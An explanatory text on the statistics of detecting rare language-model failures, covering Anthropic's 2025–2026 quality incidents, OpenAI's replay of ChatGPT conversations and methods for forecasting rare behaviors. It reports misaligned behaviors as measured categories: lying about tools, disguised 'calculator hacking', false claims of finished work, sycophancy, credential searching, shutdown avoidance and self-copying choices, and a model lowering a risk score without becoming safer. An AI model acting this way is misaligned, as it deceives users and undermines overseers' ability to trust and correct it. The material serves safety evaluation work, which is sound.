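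When the fault affected 0.8 percent of requests, its initial share, a tester who sent 50 independent requests had a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.992^50) of encountering it at least once. In the worst hour, when the share was 16 percent, the chance was 99.98 percent (1 − 0.84^50). On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18 percent, which gave a tester sending 50 requests a 9 percent chance. On Google's cloud service, the share stayed below 0.0004 percent, so a tester would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95 percent chance.

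### Bad replies among good ones

Users can encounter the fault without noticing it, because Claude gives some bad replies even when everything works. Anthropic found that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

The postmortem doesn't say how much worse the misrouted replies were. Suppose that 5 percent of replies from the right servers are plainly bad, compared with 20 percent from the wrong ones. When 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of bad replies is 0.992 × 5 + 0.008 × 20 = 5.12 percent. The sample-size formula for two models then gives:

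| Comparison | Rates of bad replies | Replies per group |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8 percent misrouted | 5 and 5.12 percent | about 524,000 |
| Before and after, 16 percent misrouted | 5 and 7.4 percent | 1,584 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 5 and 20 percent | 76 |

The overall rise in a behavior's rate equals the share of traffic affected multiplied by the rise within that share. The sample size needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the overall rise, so a fault that affects a tenth as much traffic takes about a hundred times as many replies to detect.

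The last row shows how much a company gains by recording which server produced each reply. If its engineers don't suspect the servers, they may have to compare replies by hardware, region, app version and so on, but even a Bonferroni correction for a thousand such comparisons raises the requirement only from 76 to about 230 replies per group. The company can easily get enough replies from the affected servers, which is nearly impossible for an outside tester, who can't see the routing.

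### Sticky routing

The routing was "sticky," meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore got many bad replies while others got none. The 33 percent figure doesn't account for this because it assumes that the service routes each request separately.

The table compares three ways of routing 50 requests from one tester. In the second, the tester splits the requests into five sessions of ten, and each session stays on one server. In the third, all 50 requests belong to a single session.

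| Routing | Chance of no misrouted request at 0.8 percent | Chance at 16 percent | Average number misrouted at 16 percent, among testers who meet any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request separately | 67 percent | 0.02 percent | 8 |
| Five sessions of ten | 96 percent | 42 percent | 14 |
| One session of 50 | 99.2 percent | 84 percent | 50 |

At a 16 percent share, testers get an average of 8 misrouted requests in every row. With five sessions, however, about two in five testers get none, and the rest get 10 or more. Replies within a session are correlated, as in the earlier section on repeated prompts, because they come from the same server. Many short sessions are therefore more likely to reveal such a fault than one long session, provided that a new session gets a new server.

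About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This figure counts users, while the initial 0.8 percent counts requests. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouted request. The 30 percent includes both users who got one bad reply and users whose whole session went wrong, and Anthropic didn't publish how users were distributed between the two.

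### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second incident involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes:

| Change | In effect | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
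| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions with the same two models that had been idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Two of the changes were active at once from March 26 to April 7, and none was active from April 10 to 16, at least for users who had installed the fix. A user who always chose high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. A user who kept the default effort and left sessions idle could have had problems for five weeks, then a week without them, then more problems. According to Anthropic, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and the first reports were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

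Before the first change, the company's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits, and it judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company later called it the wrong tradeoff. With more test conversations, the company could have measured the loss more precisely, but it still wouldn't have known how much quality users would give up for speed.

### A 3 percent drop from one instruction

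The April 16 instruction told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

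Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3 percent is a fall in percentage points or relative to the earlier score, and it gives neither the score nor the number of tasks. Suppose the pass rate fell by 3 points, from 50 to 47 percent. If each version gets separate tasks, 80 percent power requires:

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.485 × 0.515) + 0.8416 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.53)]² / 0.03² = (1.3853 + 0.5946)² / 0.0009 ≈ 4,356

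That is about 4,400 tasks per version, or 8,700 altogether. The other reading of "3 percent" can give a very different answer:

| Pass rate before | Tasks per version for a fall of 3 points | Tasks per version for a relative fall of 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | about 4,400 | about 17,400 (to 48.5 percent) |
| 80 percent | about 2,900 | about 4,600 (to 77.6 percent) |

An evaluation with 500 tasks per version would have only a 16 percent chance of detecting the fall from 50 to 47 percent. A team could run it, see no significant change and release the instruction in good faith.

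Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, as with Miller's paired tests. If the versions' results differ on 20 percent of tasks, the paired formula gives about 1,740 tasks. An engineer who removes one line and reruns the evaluation would naturally reuse the same tasks, so Anthropic may have needed far fewer than 4,400.

Differences between test machines can hide an effect of this size. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a summary of an Anthropic engineering post, reports a 6-percentage-point gap on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest computing resources. A comparison of two prompts therefore has to give both the same resources.

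The drop also came from one evaluation among several, so the true effect may be smaller. Both models showed it, which makes pure chance less likely, though the two results aren't fully independent if the models ran the same tasks. Withdrawing the instruction was still reasonable, since the only downside was longer replies.

### User reports as evidence

In both incidents, user reports led Anthropic to faults that its own evaluations had missed. Users have the advantage of sending many more requests than testers do. At a million requests a day, a fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests would occur 8,000 times a day, while a tester who sends 50 requests would encounter it 0.4 times on average.

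A single report can also be strong evidence. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer would be extremely unlikely if the software were working, so one saved example is enough to start an investigation. A complaint that Claude seems less intelligent is much weaker evidence, because a working model also produces disappointing replies. Anthropic said the 2026 fixes were possible because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

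Reports are much worse at measuring a rate, because they have no denominator and aren't a random sample. The number of posts about bad replies depends on three quantities:

posts = conversations × rate of bad replies × share of bad replies that people post

If 5 percent of a million conversations contain a bad reply, and people post one in 250 of those replies, there are 200 posts. That number doubles to 400 if the rate of bad replies doubles, or if the rate stays the same but a popular complaint leads people to post one in 125.

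Complaints can be hard to interpret even for a company that knows how many conversations it handled. Suppose users complain about 1 percent of ordinary conversations and 10 percent of affected ones. In a million conversations a day, a fault that affects 0.8 percent of them raises complaints from 10,000 to 10,720. That rise of 720 is much larger than the variation from random sampling, which is about √10,000 = 100 complaints a day. But news coverage, holidays and new releases also change the number of complaints, and if they cause swings of 10 percent, or 1,000 complaints a day, the company could easily miss the rise. A larger service would have the same problem, because the swings grow with the traffic. If the fault affected 16 percent of conversations, complaints would rise to 24,400, far outside those swings. This may be why reports looked normal in early August but not later.

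People also complain when a company can find no fault. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, quotes Anthropic's response that August to complaints that Claude had become less helpful. Anthropic said that its initial investigation had found no widespread issue and that it had changed neither the model nor the software that ran it. A few months earlier, the blog had quoted Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who answered similar complaints by explaining that every server loaded the same unchanging model file. These cases suggest that complaints can arise without a fault, but they don't prove it, because the company's evaluations also missed real faults in 2025, none of which an unchanged model file would have prevented.

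Users were also better at noticing the 2025 decline than at explaining it. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts speculation that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly replaced its models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand and found that server errors had caused the decline.

A user can make a report of a fault far more informative by counting sessions. According to rentierdigital's blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD filed an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions on April 2, 2026, three weeks before Anthropic published its findings. If the sessions were independent, with half before a change and half after, that number could be enough to detect a fall of about 3.4 percentage points from a 50 percent success rate. Sessions from one organization still can't show how common a fault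 is among other users.

A gradual rollout to randomly chosen users can give the company both the denominator and the random selection. Like an A/B test, it compares two groups over the same days, so news and holidays affect complaints from both. Detecting a rise in complaints from 1 to 1.2 percent takes about 42,700 independent conversations per group. With a million conversations a day, a rollout to 5 percent of users would collect 50,000 in one day, though several conversations from the same user provide less information than the same number from different users. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any future change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

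### Tests that missed the affected conversations

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so testing with uninterrupted sessions would not have detected it, however many were sampled.

Anthropic's staff were using internal builds, and an experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff all failed to catch the bug. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause after they started looking for it.

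Suppose 10 percent of test sessions sit idle for an hour and the display change hides the bug in 90 percent of those. Only 1 percent of sessions then expose the bug, so a tester needs 299 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who suspects idle sessions can pause a few on an affected build and see the model lose its reasoning. Reading the code can find the bug without sampling. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code change and the related code, the model found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

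The 2025 routing error raised a similar coverage problem, because an evaluation that sends requests straight to correctly configured servers can't detect a mistake in how the public service chooses servers. After that incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had developed more sensitive ones, which addresses the sample-size problem. For the output corruption, it added an automatic check for unexpected characters.

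Failures that produce an error message are much easier to count than misrouted requests, which returned ordinary-looking replies and left no errors in the logs. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reported an error rate of around 10 percent during an outage in June 2026, a figure that servers can calculate from their logs.

The original evaluations may have missed the effect of the shorter-messages instruction because they had too few tasks to show a 3 percent drop, or because they contained only tasks on which brevity did no harm. A broader set of evaluations could solve both problems. Outsiders can't tell which problem Anthropic had without the number of tasks and the results of the original tests.

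## OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

A company with millions of users can take its test prompts from real conversations instead of writing them. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, published in June 2026, does this by replaying old conversations with a new model before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on four OpenAI reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

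### From old conversations to a forecast

The forecast for GPT-5.4 took six steps:

1. Software removed account identifiers and personal information from conversations that users had held with an earlier model, GPT-5.2.
2. The researchers drew user messages at random from these conversations. They kept everything up to each message and deleted the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
3. GPT-5.4 wrote a new reply.
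4. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, marked whether the reply showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. An automated audit also searched for new kinds.
5. The share of replies with a given flag became the forecast for that behavior.
6. After the release, the same graders marked real GPT-5.4 replies, and the researchers compared the two rates.

The 1.3 million conversations include both those used for the replays and those used to test the forecasts. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4, in a two-week window that began a week after its release. The other three models contributed about 200,000 each, so the GPT-5.4 forecast used far fewer than 1.3 million conversations.

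Models also have trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests. It correctly classified 99 to 100 percent of conventional tests.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

Of the 20 categories, 11 are kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine are other behaviors, most of them deceptive. The table gives rates for six of the categories, in flagged replies per 100,000. The error factor is the larger of the two rates, forecast or actual, divided by the smaller.

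| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

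OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the actual rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Random variation explains part of the error for rare behaviors. If a behavior occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 200,000 contains 10 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so even a perfect replay would often be off by a third. At 250 per 100,000, the same sample contains 500 cases on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, which is less than 5 percent of the count. The errors for fabricated facts and calculator hacking are far too large to be due to chance.

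A median error factor of 1.5 is also less impressive than it sounds, because rates often change little between releases. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error, going by the published rates for the 20 categories.

Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts against this assumption and against OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. They converted that test's results into rates by fitting a line through the results for three earlier models. The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers only nine categories of disallowed content. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, before the release. They later made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the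 outcomes. They subsequently corrected two errors in the baseline figures. Both errors had favored the replay.

| Forecasts | p-value against Challenging Prompts | p-value against GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Filed March 6 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Filed April 20 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

The replay therefore beat Challenging Prompts, but the researchers don't treat the final result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The replay didn't beat the assumption of no change.

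The replay did better on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of those categories, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favors the replay, because assuming no change is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the categories with large changes. Still, a company mainly wants warning of large changes, and the replay correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

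The replay also predicted the direction of most large changes. Over three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. The replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt. In all five cases where the two methods differed, the replay was right, and the paired test described earlier gives p = 2 × 0.5^5, or about 0.06. When small changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

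### The discovery of calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a new misbehavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

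They ran this audit afterward, when the company already knew about the behavior, and it was an easy case. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. That puts it above the 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4, so fewer than 1,000 replies would have given a 95 percent chance of at least one case. (The auditor would still have had to recognize it as misbehavior.)

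The same behavior then produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce about three flags in 200,000 replies, while the actual rate would produce 70. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations now matched real use, any large gap had to come from the replay software. The researchers concluded that differences between the replay and the live service caused most of the biggest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since replaced the part of the software it suspected.

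### What 200,000 replies can detect

OpenAI writes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and has only a 63 percent chance of containing at least one.

By the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of at least one case requires a rate of 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. Detecting a change requires a much higher rate. The shortcut from the launch-day calculations, n = 23.5/p, gives the number of replies per model needed to detect a doubling from a low rate p with 80 percent power. For n = 200,000:

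p = 23.5/200,000 = 0.0001175, or about 1 in 8,500

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit for new behaviors would detect one only if the sample contained at least 10 cases of it. They allowed for up to 10 new behaviors and a 5 percent risk of missing at least one, which leaves a 0.5 percent risk for each. If a behavior is common enough to produce 20 cases per sample on average, the chance of seeing fewer than 10 is 0.5 percent. With 700,000 replies, the detection threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000, or 1 in 35,000.

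| Goal | Average number of cases needed | Lowest rate with 200,000 replies | Lowest rate with 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 63 percent chance of at least one case | 1 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| A 95 percent chance of at least one case | 3 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 433,000 |
| A 99.5 percent chance of at least ten cases | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| An 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling | 23.5 from the old model | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 55,000 |

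The sample size in the last row is per model. Seven of the 20 categories, including extremism, self-harm and sexual content involving minors, had rates below 1 in 8,500 in GPT-5.2. Comparing 200,000 replies per model would miss a doubling in one of these rates more than a fifth of the time, and most of the time for the rarest. For example, if the rate of extremism doubled from 0.9 per 100,000, the comparison would find only about two cases from the old model and four from the new one.

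These figures also assume a perfect grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would add 20 false cases to a sample of 200,000.

Even a very large replay can miss a serious failure. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has a 9.5 percent chance of including at least one instance.

### A test with public conversations

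Outside researchers can't get ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats.

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies in 19 categories. They calculated the detection limit as above. One case in 100,000 replies is a rate of 0.001 percent, and a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

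The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average. For the eight misaligned behaviors in the list, the average factor was 3.6. It rose to 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, which outside testers usually can't see either. Williams and colleagues, who used fewer models, report an average of 2.4 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

An error factor of 3 is small enough for distinguishing common behaviors from rare ones, since the rates span four orders of magnitude, but too large for tracking most updates. Of the 27 changes in disallowed content mentioned above, 23 were smaller than threefold. Testing two models on the same WildChat prompts should cancel some of the error, but Williams and colleagues found that this identified the better model only 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

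Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agentic work (long tasks with tools) as in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that ratio, because 95 percent of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting.

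### Why more conversations don't fix the wrong sample

Replaying all million WildChat conversations would have reduced the random error but left the mismatch with current use. Suppose that 80 percent of real conversations are ordinary chats, with 5 failures per 100,000, and 20 percent are agentic tasks, with 50 per 100,000. The overall rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 per 100,000. A tester whose sample contains only chats would typically get these results:

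| Chats replayed | Failures | 95 percent interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 1 million | 50 | 3.7 to 6.6 |
| 10 million | 500 | 4.6 to 5.5 |

Every interval misses the true rate of 14. The larger samples only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

If the sample contains some agentic tasks, the tester can estimate the two rates separately and combine them in the right proportions, but this can still take a very large sample. If 1 percent of conversations are agentic, a sample of 100,000 includes 1,000 agentic tasks, which produce half a failure on average. Reaching 20 agentic failures would take 4 million conversations, compared with 40,000 if the tester collected only agentic tasks.

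OpenAI's private sample is incomplete too, because it excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, API requests and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore don't directly cover any of these.

How people use the models also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. They sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

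### Behavior that builds over several replies

The replay generates one reply per conversation. The sampled message can come late in a long exchange, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the replay won't show whether the new model would have steered the conversation elsewhere.

Suppose an old model never gives in when a user presses it to agree. The new model gives in 2 percent of the time if it held firm in its previous reply, and 90 percent of the time if it has just given in. Every replayed conversation contains only the old model's firm replies, so the replay finds a rate of 2 percent at every point. In real use, if the rate at one reply is g, the rate at the next is:

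0.02 × (1 − g) + 0.9 × g = 0.02 + 0.88g

The rate starts at 2 percent and reaches 3.8 percent at the second reply and 12 percent at the tenth. Replaying ten times as many conversations would only make the 2 percent estimate more precise. The replay can also overestimate the rate if the old model gave in often, because it would then start the new model from conversations that the new model would rarely have reached by itself.

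In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That suggests the problem is small for most of their categories, though it may matter for a few. Emotional reliance seems likely to develop over many messages, and its actual rate was three times the forecast. Problems with the replay software could also explain that gap.

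OpenAI tests mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm separately in long conversations, with another model playing a difficult user. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that such tests can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges. The tests measure the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. Because the simulated users are difficult, the results don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter these problems.

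### Replay results in system cards

OpenAI now publishes replay results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. It estimated that 56 per 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would violate the harassment policy. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July system card for GPT-5.6, was 8.6 per 100,000.

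When OpenAI replayed conversations with both models using the same software, harassment was not among the significant changes, even though the later card's harassment rate is 85 percent lower than the earlier card's. OpenAI had substantially revised its replay software between the two cards, which probably explains most of the difference. The July card's predicted changes come from comparing one replay with another, which cancels errors that affect both models equally.

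OpenAI tested the changes for significance using Fisher's exact test, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and no correction for multiple comparisons. Four were significant: sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, harmful mental health replies fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent, concealed uncertainty fell by 10 percent, and false claims of finished work fell by about 30 percent. With 20 categories, chance alone could produce up to two significant results on average, though Fisher's test usually produces fewer. A lenient threshold makes sense for an early warning, when missing a real rise is worse than investigating a false one. It also reduces the sample needed to detect the rise in sexual content with 80 percent power, from about 235,000 replies per model at the usual 5 percent level to about 185,000 at the 10 percent level.

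The card also checks the replay by comparing GPT-5.5's replayed rates with its real ones. The median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI plotted these errors against the range that would contain about 90 percent of them if chance were the only cause. Most of the errors for disallowed content fell within that range, but several for misaligned behavior exceeded it.

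For coding agents, a replay also has to simulate files, commands and network services, because an untested model could do damage on live systems. OpenAI uses another language model to produce the tools' responses. In the September replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a judge shown the real and replayed versions of the same task mistook the replayed one for the real one 42.6 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

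In that replay, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports this as a 53 percent fall without naming a significance test, but the counts are enough for a rough one. If the models were equally likely to be flagged, the difference between the counts would have a standard error of about √(34 + 73) = 10.3. The observed difference of 39 is 3.8 standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the fall is less certain, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 30 to 69 percent. Despite the overall fall, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

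## Estimating failures too rare to count

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, a tester would need about 30 million replies, far more than even OpenAI replayed. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer replies. Some measure how close each query comes to producing the failure and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Others measure the failure rate in altered versions of the model, where the failure is common, and use it to calculate the rate in the original model.

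### The riskiest query in a hundred thousand

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces a particular behavior. A single reply shows only whether the behavior occurred, so two queries that both got harmless replies in a test can carry very different risks, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

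The more queries a service handles, the riskier its riskiest query is likely to be. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth in five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Rank the scores. The share S of all queries that score above the i-th highest is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
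5. For n queries in real use, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the behavior, the tenth riskiest has a 1-in-a-million chance, and the eight between them lie on the line. Then a is about −5.68 and b about −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so ψ = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41 and p is 1.7 percent. The same line gives these forecasts:

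| Queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.78 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | −1.19 |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds.

Extreme value theory is the reason to expect a straight line. Its counterpart to the central limit theorem applies to the highest of many observations instead of their average. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum tends toward one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. In its upper tail, S is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so ln S falls in a straight line with slope −1/β. The theorem doesn't guarantee this family for any particular model or determine how far into the tail the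 line begins.

### Forecasts for misuse and misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they generated 100,000 queries meant to elicit the answer. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without sampling replies. They also generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely the model was, with each one, to choose the misaligned option in two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

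With 900 test queries, 86 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 misuse queries were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72 percent were within that range. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

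The forecasts for misaligned actions were off by only about 15 percent on average. When no system prompt in the test set made the misaligned option more likely than not, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. Misaligned actions were easier to forecast, probably because a model seldom gives either of the two options it is offered a tiny probability.

The probability of one sentence also excludes every paraphrase of it. As a check, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. The forecasts were again off by a factor of about 1.5. This check covered only fairly high probabilities, because a query has to fail about once in 100 replies for a failure to appear in the sample.

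A service can also fail when no single query is risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or 9.5 percent. Forecasts of such combined risks were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they didn't have the resources to test that.

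### When the test set lacks the worst kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, state that the forecast assumes the scores stay on the line far beyond the test set and the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, a test of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them (0.9999^1,000), in which case the line describes only the other queries. A million real queries will contain about 100 of that kind.

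Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real prompts from WildChat that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues tested much longer extrapolations than this. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random error in a line fitted to ten points tends to push forecasts up, so the shape of the tail must have pushed these forecasts down by more.

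Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst cases fall on the line. In a game where users try to extract a password from a small model, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for passwords not included in the training. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Training against a risk score can teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They looked for this in 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

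### Reweighting failures from an altered model

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample instead from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. They then correct for the alteration with a technique called importance sampling. For k replies from the altered model:

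estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over the failures of (probability under the real model / probability under the altered model)

Suppose the failure is always the same reply, which the real model gives once in 10,000 replies and the altered model gives once in 10. In 500 replies, the altered model fails about 50 times. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. A sample of 500 replies from the real model would contain no failures 95 percent of the time.

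On small models, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It also worked for sycophancy, where the reduction was larger than for made-up facts because sycophantic replies were rarer.

The estimates also showed that the probability of a harmful reply can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent with the worst rewrite.

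They then used estimates for 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test than the earlier forecasts, because the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first and the random split could put rewrites of the same request in both.

### Measuring a code flaw where it is common

Researchers can also estimate the real model's failure rate by extrapolating from altered models. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measured how often a series of altered models complied with harmful requests. As the alteration became weaker, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line, which they extended to the unaltered model. They stress that this linear trend is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

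Reichherzer and colleagues built on this with their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). In their main example, a model completes one line of code that checks whether a secret token is correct. The safe answer is a comparison designed to take the same time whatever the token. An ordinary equality check counts as a failure because its running time can reveal something about the secret. This failure usually doesn't appear in 2,000 runs, and counting it directly takes a few hundred thousand.

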